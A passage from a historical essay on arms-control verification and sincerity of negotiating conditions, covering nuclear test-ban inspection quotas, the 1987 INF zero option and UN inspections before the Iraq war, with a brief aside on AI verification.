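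The bargaining over troop numbers continued for two more years. In 1956 the United States rejected the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million and proposed 2.5 million for itself and the Soviet Union. Stassen argued that the old figures had been tied to conditions that Moscow did not accept. In April 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to 2.5 million as a first stage, but demanded a second-stage cut to 1.5 million and in effect postponed the question of the alliances. That summer the Americans offered later cuts to 2.1 million and 1.7 million, on condition that the two sides made progress on their political disputes. Moscow rejected the condition, and the talks on manpower deadlocked.

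## Inspection demands in the nuclear test ban talks

The disarmament packages of the mid-1950s failed, but interest in ending nuclear tests continued. Fallout had made testing unpopular, especially after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The United States and the Soviet Union again disagreed about the order of steps. The United States wanted controls set up before testing stopped, while the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first because it feared that inspectors admitted before there was a treaty would be spies. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical disputes, the Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed in 1957 to accept control posts on its territory before signing a treaty. It also accepted a British suggestion that technical groups study how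 to monitor a ban.

### The Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. An American series was due to start within weeks. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick and proposed a meeting of scientists. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political question, but soon agreed to the meeting.

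The two governments had different ideas of what the meeting was for. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but the US government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The scientists agreed fairly easily that they could detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Deep underground explosions were harder to detect, because they release no radioactive debris and the only evidence of them is ground shaking, which earthquakes also cause.

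At the time, scientists accepted only one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every recording station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and at some stations the ground drops first. With a small event, however, the first movement can disappear into the background noise. The experts also had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

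The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, and both sides agreed to recommend a network based on his plan. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events the network could not identify, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts did not settle who would order the inspections. The West wanted every suspicious event to be inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

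Eisenhower then offered to negotiate a treaty and to stop testing for a year from 31 October. All three countries rushed through more tests before the deadline. The Soviet Union held its last two on 1 and 3 November, but McDonnell (2023) notes in *Working with the Adversary* that Eisenhower chose to overlook them. The moratorium lasted almost three years.

### New data and the muffled explosion

Data from Hardtack II, the last American test series before the moratorium, suggested that underground explosions shook the ground less than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given size. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be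 indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then described how a country might hide a test. An explosion normally crushes the rock around it. If the bomb were set off in a large enough cavity, the rock would only flex and spring back, and Latter calculated that this could make the seismic signal up to 300 times smaller. A government panel thought ten times was more realistic.

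Soviet officials asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. This was a fair question about motive, but a careful government has to study evasion too. Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory in Geneva, was a leading supporter of a ban. The method also turned out to be difficult. In 1962 the United States planned a $3.2 million cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started construction.

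The Soviet response to Hardtack II looked evasive. Moscow refused to consider the data because the instruments were not the type the Geneva experts had specified. McDonnell writes that Soviet scientists at technical talks in late 1959 were under instructions to ignore or dispute evidence for intrusive inspection. Yet some of their criticisms were sound. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two useful explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure the explosions' size.

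The Soviets were also right that the American earthquake figures were too high. In their collection of declassified documents, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) report that the Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that secrecy delayed the correction for several years. Richards and Zavales estimate that the true number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion was roughly zero a year. An observer in 1959 who trusted the side that discussed the evidence more openly would have accepted the less accurate estimate.

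### From twenty inspections to seven

In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the parties could avoid the veto by agreeing in advance on a fixed number of inspections each year, so that nobody would need to vote on individual cases. He gave no figure but said that "no large number would be necessary". In February 1960 the United States proposed about 20 a year in the Soviet Union, under a treaty that would allow underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75. Moscow accepted the threshold in March, on the condition that the parties also agree to a moratorium on smaller tests.

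The two sides seemed close to a deal until the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. The figures below come mainly from Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and from Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator under Kennedy.

| Date | Yearly inspections the United States wanted on Soviet territory | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
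| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Khrushchev renewed his offer in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He seems to have believed it met the American terms. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor of the Saturday Review*, a Soviet official named Zhukov told the editor, Norman Cousins, that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected the offer. Zhukov said that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him two or three inspections would be enough. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Kuznetsov, attributed a similar offer to Arthur Dean, the American negotiator.

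Dean denied it in a letter to Washington, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). He wrote that he had answered "emphatically no" to two or three inspections and had later said that the figure must be nearer eight to ten. But he also reported that when Kuznetsov complained that Dean had earlier spoken of a "small" number, he decided to specify what "small" meant. If Khrushchev had honestly misunderstood, he would have seen the United States demand more inspections as soon as he agreed to the number he thought it wanted, which is how a government with a pretext behaves. Dean's letter makes a misunderstanding more plausible than an American trick, though he wrote it after the dispute had begun and had his own conduct to defend.

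Dean also told Kuznetsov that two or three inspections a year were too few. He argued that the United States would never dare to use the last one and be left with none, so it would really have only one.

### Was the gap technical or political?

The original American quota was a share of the events that instruments could not identify. Richards and Zavales give the share as 30%, while Burr and Montford give 20%, which matches Dean's formula of one inspection for every five events. By August 1962, American research had cut the expected number of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 to 10–15 a year. Applying the old shares to the new count gives two to five inspections, which overlaps with Khrushchev's offer.

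The Americans had a reason not to apply the old shares. They had dropped the threshold earlier that year, so the treaty would now cover small explosions, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. By the revised figures, the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 but 170 above 4.0. Even so, a quota could deter cheating without covering most events. If inspectors visited one suspicious event in five at random, and always recognised a test when they visited one, a country that conducted five secret tests would have a 67% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

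In his 1963 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner proposed a compromise in which the United States would accept three inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union and two more in the Kurile Islands alone. Almost three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuriles and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets, and this arrangement would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere. Kennedy was already willing to consider five or six. Wiesner did not know whether Moscow wanted a treaty, was bargaining hard, or could not go above three for internal reasons. But his proposal shows that two governments that both wanted a ban could have settled their disagreement over the last few inspections.

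Many American officials did not want a ban at all. Lewis Strauss and John McCone, successive heads of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed one, as did the weapons scientist Edward Teller and much of the Pentagon. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". No inspection quota could have answered that objection. Bethe and other scientific advisers thought a ban would preserve the American lead, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the country would be safer with a treaty. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents could use a low inspection quota against him.

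Even officials who had wanted a treaty began to plan for its failure. American negotiators had at first insisted on linking a test ban to wider disarmament. The *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that when officials discussed dropping this link, one argument was that the talks would look better to the public if they broke down over controls. In February 1959 Douglas Dillon of the State Department told a White House meeting that the United States had originally wanted an agreement but now thought the Soviets would never sign an acceptable one. Propaganda had therefore "moved into the ascendency", and the aim was to avoid blame. Kennedy said much the same to congressional leaders after meeting Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. Evidently, a condition can begin as honest protection and later become a pretext without any change in its wording.

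Soviet motives are harder to establish. In ADST's oral history *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), the American negotiator Alexander Akalovsky says that the Soviets did not really want the ban they proposed in 1957 and knew that Washington would refuse it. Time's *A Bang in Asia* pointed out that the West would not test while there was hope of agreement, so the Soviet Union could also prevent Western tests without a treaty by continuing to negotiate. It broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961 with a series of tests that it had clearly been preparing for some time. The United States, whose laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable for new tests, resumed testing two weeks later with a small underground explosion.

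But Zhukov told Cousins that Khrushchev needed results to justify his policy of seeking agreements with the West. Khrushchev also had an honest motive for keeping inspectors out. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In Coe and Vaynman's model, this transparency-security trade-off gives a state reason to refuse monitoring even when its rival already knows that it is arming.

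### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without a moratorium on underground tests. Eisenhower had offered an atmospheric ban in 1959, and the United States and Britain had proposed a wider partial ban in 1962, but the Soviet Union had rejected both because they allowed underground testing to continue. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to try once more for a complete ban and to settle for a partial one if necessary. Khrushchev told him on 15 July that he would permit no inspections and was withdrawing his offer of two or three, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and Harriman saw no point in arguing.

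The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty contained no provision for verification because each side could detect the prohibited tests from outside the other's territory. Since the treaty left out underground tests, inspectors were not needed, and the United States no longer made inspections a condition of agreement.

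This compromise ended most atmospheric testing but did little to restrict those who wanted to keep developing weapons. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States maintained a large underground testing programme. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China, which would not sign. The treaty is therefore good evidence that both governments wanted to end atmospheric tests, but it does little to show that either would have accepted a complete ban.

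Later advances in seismology provide a better test of whether inadequate detection was the main obstacle to a complete ban. In the early 1960s seismologists found that an earthquake produces much stronger waves along the earth's surface than an explosion whose waves through the interior are of similar size. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s this and other advances had given the United States the monitoring capability it had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network. If detection had been the main obstacle, a complete ban should have followed fairly soon, but governments did not agree on a text until 1996, and the United States has still not ratified it.

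### Joint measurements in the 1980s

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, that it could not verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series. Gorbachev extended the halt several times before Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. The complaint about timing had been strong in 1958, when Moscow announced its halt just before an American series, but it was weaker against an eighteen-month pause during which the United States kept testing.

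Moscow also relaxed its position on access. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that American seismologists could install recording stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The first began work that July. The stations recorded earthquakes and background noise, and showed how well seismic waves travelled through the region's rock. This was a real concession from a government that had once called inspectors spies. But when Soviet nuclear testing resumed, the seismologists had to switch off their instruments during the tests, so they could not yet measure a Soviet weapon.

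The rock mattered because of an older dispute. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Estimates of an explosion's size depend on local geology. Richards and Zavales quote these formulas, in which m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

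A legal explosion of 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would estimate the yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts made some correction for geology but disagreed about how large it should be.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the explosive. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. Seismologists could compare this figure with seismic readings taken far away. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, which came into force that year.

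The experiment helped settle whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit, but it measured large explosions that both sides knew about in advance. It could not show whether anyone would detect a small, secret explosion, and it did not address the American wish to keep testing.

Joint technical work is most useful for judging sincerity when each government says beforehand which result would satisfy it. Sincere and insincere governments can both cite uncertainty as grounds for objecting before the measurements, but a government that still objects afterwards has to find a new reason. In 1958, governments asked their scientists what a network could detect without first agreeing how much undetected cheating they would tolerate, and governments could make the same mistake in joint research on AI verification. Measurements cannot settle how much cheating to tolerate, because that depends on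 how dangerous governments think the alternative is. A change of position after new data does not prove bad faith, since the Hardtack II tests gave honest officials good reason to ask for more inspections, even though the estimates were wrong.

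## The zero option and the missile treaty of 1987

While the Reagan administration refused to join Gorbachev's test halt, it was moving towards a treaty that would abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. The two governments signed the treaty in December 1987, on terms close to a 1981 American offer that several officials in Washington had expected Moscow to refuse. Rivals seldom accept a condition of that kind, and this case shows what the side that set it did next.

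### NATO's deadline

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in western Europe. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, argued in 1977 that American-Soviet limits on intercontinental weapons had made the American promise to defend Europe with nuclear weapons less believable. He wanted a new balance within Europe.

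NATO responded on 12 December 1979 with what became known as the dual-track decision. NATO (1979) announced that it would station 572 new American missiles in Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. At the same time, the United States would offer to negotiate limits on such missiles on both sides. Deployment was due to begin in 1983.

The decision set no precondition, since neither side had to do anything before talks could start. It was closer to conditional restraint with a deadline, because NATO would deploy unless the talks gave it a reason not to. The communiqué was vague about what would count as a reason, with NATO promising only to examine its needs "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations".

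The deadline also put pressure on the governments that had set it. Large protest movements opposed the missiles, and the host countries could still change their minds. Time reported that by mid-1981 the administration believed it had to at least appear to seek progress, or the allies would block the deployments. The United States therefore entered the talks partly to meet a condition set by its allies.

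### The offer of November 1981

On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. The Soviet Union had about 250 SS-20s in place and was adding roughly one a week, while the first American missile was still two years from deployment. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense and the offer's main advocate, had extended it to SS-20s in Asia because the Soviets could move them west.

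Schmidt called the offer a realistic basis for negotiations, according to The Press (1981), a New Zealand newspaper. Time's *A New Numbers Game* described a different zero option proposed by Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, under which NATO would drop its plans and Moscow would reduce its own missiles by an amount he did not specify.

The claim that Washington wanted a refusal rests partly on later recollections. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, quotes Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who called the zero option "a formula for stalemate" that would let the deployments go ahead. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said some of its designers believed they had found a proposal that "would not get a yes". Perle recalled that his superior, defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, was wary at first because he feared the Soviets would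 accept. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected that the offer was not negotiable and would look like cover for a build-up.

Graham's agency and Haig's department had wanted to tell Moscow from the start that the United States would consider equal ceilings above zero. They lost that argument, so their accounts need some caution, but documents from 1981 give them considerable support. The CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), a briefing memorandum for its director, reports a general consensus that no conceivable agreement was both negotiable with the Soviets and in the American interest. The political aims were therefore "paramount": to keep allied governments behind the deployments and to convince the public that Soviet intransigence was to blame for the lack of an agreement.

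In October 1981, Reagan's national security adviser circulated a memorandum, *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (Allen, 1981). It argued that a long stalemate would help the deployments most if the Soviets caused it by refusing a proposal that had captured the European imagination. It also suggested that the offer could make Reagan a candidate for the Nobel Peace Prize.

Yet the same memorandum gives military reasons for calling zero "really the right position to take". Pentagon studies had found that only a level near zero would much reduce the threat to NATO, because the Soviet Union had more missiles than it needed to hit every important target. The author greatly feared a generous-looking Soviet offer to go from 250 SS-20s to 150 while NATO deployed nothing. Zero would also be easier to verify than a ceiling, since inspectors who counted launchers could miss the spare missiles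 kept to reload them.

The CIA's arms control staff likewise wanted a zero option that would leave the United States better off if Moscow accepted it. Weinberger's department proposed that the Soviets also scrap a shorter-range missile, the SS-12/22. The CIA staff objected that allies and critics would not take such an offer seriously. Reagan approved the offer without that demand in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 15* (1981). A government that wanted only a refusal would have had little reason to leave out a demand that made Soviet acceptance less likely.

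Perle's motives are less clear than the recollections suggest. According to the CIA memorandum, he believed that the allies would never accept the new missiles and that the programme made little military sense. If so, he was offering to trade something he thought nearly worthless for the whole SS-20 force, and he could have welcomed either answer. Weinberger argued similarly at a meeting on 13 October that the Soviets would certainly reject the offer but that the United States would benefit either way.

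### What Reagan wanted

Reagan later wrote that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", acknowledging that public opinion mattered. He also seems to have wanted the result. Wilson (2025), a State Department historian, writes in *Power and Peril in Reagan’s Last Cold War Chapter* that he at first doubted that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but that two decades of studying the records convinced him. Wilson cites minutes from December 1984 that give the president's goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

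That evidence dates from three years after the offer, and Reagan's views in 1981 were less settled. HuffPost's *Did Reagan Favor Abolishing Nuclear Weapons?* reports that at the October meeting he asked whether the United States really wanted a zero option for battlefield weapons, which it needed against larger Soviet armies. His diary for January 1982 records both motives. He had told his negotiators that he wanted no nuclear missiles in Europe, and that any walkout must come from the Soviet side.

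His directive told the negotiators to act in good faith and seek "global, equal and verifiable levels". Wittner points out that it gave them no fallback position. The word "levels" could mean a number above zero, but nobody had authority to offer one.

### The walk in the woods

Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation in Geneva, thought the zero option was a good opening position but doubted that Moscow would ever accept it. In July 1982 he took his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, for a walk outside the city. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of Wilson's (2024) biography of Nitze, describes how the two men sat on a pile of felled trees while Kvitsinsky read four papers that Nitze had not cleared with anyone in Washington. They discussed a compromise that would give each side 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s to that number, and NATO would deploy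 only cruise missiles and give up the Pershing II, which could reach its targets in minutes.

Richard Boverie, the arms control director on the National Security Council staff, found the ideas intriguing but warned that Nitze had gone far beyond his instructions. By discussing a number above zero, Nitze might have undercut the official offer and exposed the administration to charges of double-dealing. Reagan's government rejected the formula in September, and so did Moscow, though Moscow's reasons are less well documented. The formula would have allowed new American missiles into Europe, which the Soviet position ruled out, and Moscow had also been demanding compensation for British and French nuclear forces.

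A government using its offer as a pretext would have rejected the compromise, but Reagan could also have rejected it because he believed in zero or expected better terms after the missiles arrived. In the spring of 1983 he wrote that the Soviets would not move until the United States had its missiles in Europe.

Each government suspected the other of making offers designed to be refused. In November 1982 the CIA director, William Casey, warned Reagan to expect an "unacceptable but publicly appealing" Soviet offer, followed by a campaign to blame American inflexibility. Moscow might propose a ceiling of 200 missiles on each side, with British and French missiles counted as Western. The Soviet Union already had 200 SS-20s in its European territory, so it could comply by scrapping obsolete missiles and keep all its SS-20s.

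In March 1983 Reagan himself departed from the zero option by offering an interim agreement with equal numbers of warheads worldwide, though he noted in his diary that zero would remain the stated goal. The two sides did not reach a deal. The West German parliament approved the deployments on 22 November, and Soviet negotiators walked out the next day. By then the Soviet Union had 360 SS-20s, up from 140 when NATO made its decision in 1979. Events had so far gone as the sceptics in Washington had predicted.

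### Soviet acceptance

The two sides spent much of 1984 arguing about how to resume talks. That summer Moscow proposed negotiations on the "militarization of space", which American officials took to be aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Washington agreed to talk about space if the talks also covered ballistic missiles, which pass through space. Soviet officials complained that the United States was imposing a precondition. American officials replied that they had accepted the proposal and only wanted to discuss the whole subject.

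In January 1985 the two governments agreed to hold parallel talks on intermediate-range missiles, intercontinental weapons and space. The Soviet delegation then linked all three. *The Strategic Concept*, the next chapter of Wilson's biography, quotes an American negotiator's report of "heavy stress" on the connection between a ban on space weapons and a missile agreement. Now Moscow, in turn, had set a condition that its rival seemed sure to refuse. Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that March, still held to it at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. He and Reagan came close to agreeing on sweeping cuts there, but Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

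On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the link for intermediate-range missiles. In April he offered to eliminate shorter-range missiles as well, and in July he gave up the remaining SS-20s in Asia. The Soviet Union had then accepted more than Reagan had asked for in 1981.

Historians disagree about what led to the 1987 treaty. Wilson credits Reagan's ambition, Nitze's bureaucratic skill and Gorbachev's wish to reduce nuclear arsenals. Wittner gives most of the credit to the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons. The October 1981 memorandum had predicted that Moscow would never dismantle real missiles in exchange for "paper airplanes" and would change its position only if it truly feared deployment. The order of events fits that prediction. The wording of the offer had barely changed by 1987, but the offer had improved because the United States now had missiles of its own to remove. But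 the Soviet Union also had a very different leader by then, so the deployments cannot fully explain the treaty.

In the spring of 1987, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger wanted to add a condition, arguing that any agreement should also deal with the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. The administration kept its offer open, unlike in 1955, when Washington backed away from its own terms after Moscow came close to accepting them.

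### Inspection anywhere

In early 1987 American negotiators also sought the right to inspect, at short notice, any place where they suspected the Soviet Union of hiding missiles, including undeclared sites. Earlier Soviet governments would have refused at once. Gorbachev's negotiators said they were ready for intrusive inspection and wanted it to cover private factories and American bases in other countries too.

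American intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers then had to consider Soviet inspectors arriving at their own buildings. In August Washington dropped its demand to inspect any site and asked to inspect declared sites instead. The Joint Chiefs had raised the same problem about the chemical weapons proposal of 1984.

The administration explained its retreat by saying that a complete ban needed less inspection than a ceiling. If a country may keep 100 missiles, inspectors have to establish that it does not have 101, but under a ban a single missile proves a violation. The 1981 memorandum had made a similar argument, so this was not just an excuse invented for the occasion. Moscow agreed to a worldwide ban in July, a month before the American retreat, but Soviet willingness to accept inspection had also become clear by then, so the timing does not show which reason mattered more. The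 internal record is also incomplete, since the Office of the Historian's *Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989)* lists the official documentary volume on the talks from 1984 to 1988 as still awaiting clearance.

Whatever the main reason, Washington made agreement easier by replacing the demand Moscow had accepted with a milder one. A government that needed Moscow to refuse would have chosen a harder one. Still, Washington seems not to have expected that it would have to abide by its original demand.

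Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors first checked each side's declared numbers, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. By comparison, Khrushchev had offered two or three inspections a year in 1962.

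Each country could also keep a permanent team of inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk mattered because it was still building an intercontinental missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the SS-20. Inspectors had no right to search undeclared sites, so either country could have hidden missiles, but it could not have test-fired them without a serious risk of detection.

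By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Because the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, even an American official who had hoped for a refusal in 1981 could find the result attractive in 1987. Rejecting his own best-known arms control proposal would also have embarrassed Reagan. American acceptance therefore shows that his government would take a very favourable deal when Moscow offered one, but it does not show whether the government would have accepted an even trade.

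A state that doubts its rival's sincerity can therefore test it by accepting the condition, but this can be risky. Gorbachev limited the risk by making the exchange mutual and verified, so the Soviet Union eliminated missiles as the United States did the same. A state that must disarm before its rival does anything has no such protection if the rival then asks for more.

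## Weapons inspections before the invasion of Iraq

As a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. In return, Iraq could hope for an end to sanctions. UN inspectors left in December 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating. A year later the Council offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, but Iraq refused to let it in. British intelligence judged in 2000 that oil smuggling had left Saddam Hussein under little pressure to negotiate. Saddam also suspected that Washington would never let sanctions end while he was in power.

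He had some grounds for this suspicion. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation into the war, found that President George W. Bush decided at the end of 2001 to pursue regime change in Iraq. Prime Minister Tony Blair wanted to stand with the United States, but his legal advisers told him Britain could not lawfully fight to replace a government. Britain's stated aim was therefore to disarm Iraq. British officials hoped to reconcile the two aims with an ultimatum telling Saddam to readmit the inspectors or face the consequences.

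### The meeting of 23 July 2002

Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, had already reported in February 2002 that the US administration was considering setting the bar for such an ultimatum "so high that Saddam Hussein would be unable to comply". In July he reported that the United States had decided to act and that only the method and timing were undecided.

He repeated the warning to Blair and his senior colleagues on 23 July. The record of that meeting became public in 2005 and is in PBS News Hour's *Text of Downing Street Memo* (2005). Dearlove told the meeting that Washington now saw war as inevitable, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, thought the case for war was thin, since Saddam was not threatening his neighbours and had less capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. He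 suggested an ultimatum on inspectors, which "would also help with the legal justification for the use of force". Blair said it would make a big difference, politically and legally, if Saddam refused to let the inspectors in.

The ministers discussed how a refusal from Saddam would help them, but the record does not mention what Britain would do if he agreed and the inspectors found no weapons.

Danner (2005), in *The Secret Way to War*, argues that the record confirms Bush had decided on war by July 2002 and only the justification remained to be arranged. This is a fair reading of Dearlove's report, but the report is a British official's account of conversations in Washington. The Inquiry reported that those involved did not think the meeting had taken any decisions. According to the record, many American officials also saw no point in an ultimatum, which does not suggest a carefully planned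 American pretext. Anyone who had already decided on war had good reason to dislike an ultimatum, because Saddam might accept it.

Five days later Blair wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." He described the UN as the simplest way to establish grounds for war. He thought Saddam was unlikely to admit inspectors and would obstruct them if he did.

### Resolution 1441

Bush agreed in September to go through the UN, after British officials made clear that they could not otherwise join a war. On 12 September he challenged the General Assembly to act, and on 16 September Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors "without conditions".

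British ministers had planned to demand this step, but the United States and Britain now said that the 1999 inspection terms were too weak. The new terms took eight weeks to negotiate, and the Security Council adopted them unanimously on 8 November as Resolution 1441. The resolution, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), gave Iraq a "final opportunity to comply" and 30 days to submit a full declaration of its weapons programmes. Inspectors could enter any building, stop traffic around a site and take Iraqi officials abroad with their families for interviews. False statements or omissions in the declaration, combined with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach.

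Iraq accepted the new terms on 13 November and repeated that it had no such weapons. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* explains that the terms also overrode a 1998 agreement that had placed special conditions on visits to presidential sites. Accepting them was a serious concession. Coe and Vaynman report that in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discussed whether giving way to inspectors would endanger the regime. The same office was responsible for hiding weapons work and for Saddam's personal security.

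The resolution was much less clear about what would happen if Iraq failed to comply. It warned of "serious consequences", a phrase that ASIL's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* says was widely understood to include armed force. The American ambassador assured the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers", but added that if the Council failed to act on a further violation, nothing in the resolution would stop a member state from enforcing UN demands itself. Syria said it had voted in favour only after receiving assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to attack Iraq.

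Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, called the American position "irreconcilable" with that of France and Russia. The drafters worked around this by leaving open how serious a breach had to be, who would decide, and whether war would need a second resolution. The Council therefore agreed on how to inspect Iraq but not on what result would be good enough, much as governments had done with test-ban monitoring in 1958.

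### The inspectors' reports

The inspectors returned in November, and Iraq delivered its declaration on 7 December. British intelligence found "no serious attempt" in it to answer the questions left over from the 1990s, and Blair called it "patently false". According to a memoir by Douglas Feith, then a senior Pentagon official, Bush told his National Security Council on 18 December, "We've got what we need now, to show America that Saddam won't disarm himself." In the Inquiry's account, Washington had concluded before the inspectors properly began their work that Iraq would not take its final opportunity.

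Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council on 27 January that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted the need to disarm. Blair had said publicly the day before that a failure by Iraq to cooperate fully would be enough to justify war, even if inspectors found no weapons. On 31 January Bush told Blair that the military campaign could begin around 10 March.

Later reports were more encouraging. On 14 February Blix said his teams had found no banned weapons and that the items Iraq had not accounted for might not exist, though Iraq still had to answer questions about them. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no evidence of continuing nuclear weapons work. By early March Iraq was destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range. On 7 March Blix told the Council that Iraqi initiatives had accelerated since the end of January.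 He would not call this immediate cooperation, and said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

### From disarmament to departure

On the same day, Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a deadline of 17 March. By then the Council would have to conclude that Iraq was cooperating fully and "yielding possession of all weapons", which Iraq could not do if it had none.

Blair tried to soften the demand on Iraq by proposing six specific tests that it would have to pass within ten days, partly because the president of Chile, whose vote he needed, had asked for benchmarks. A government that wants compliance should welcome such tests, because its rival then knows exactly what to do. American officials had already opposed benchmarks because they might delay the military timetable, and Bush told Blair that there should be "no more deals". The tests won no support from other members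 of the Security Council either, many of whom thought the accompanying resolution would authorise war.

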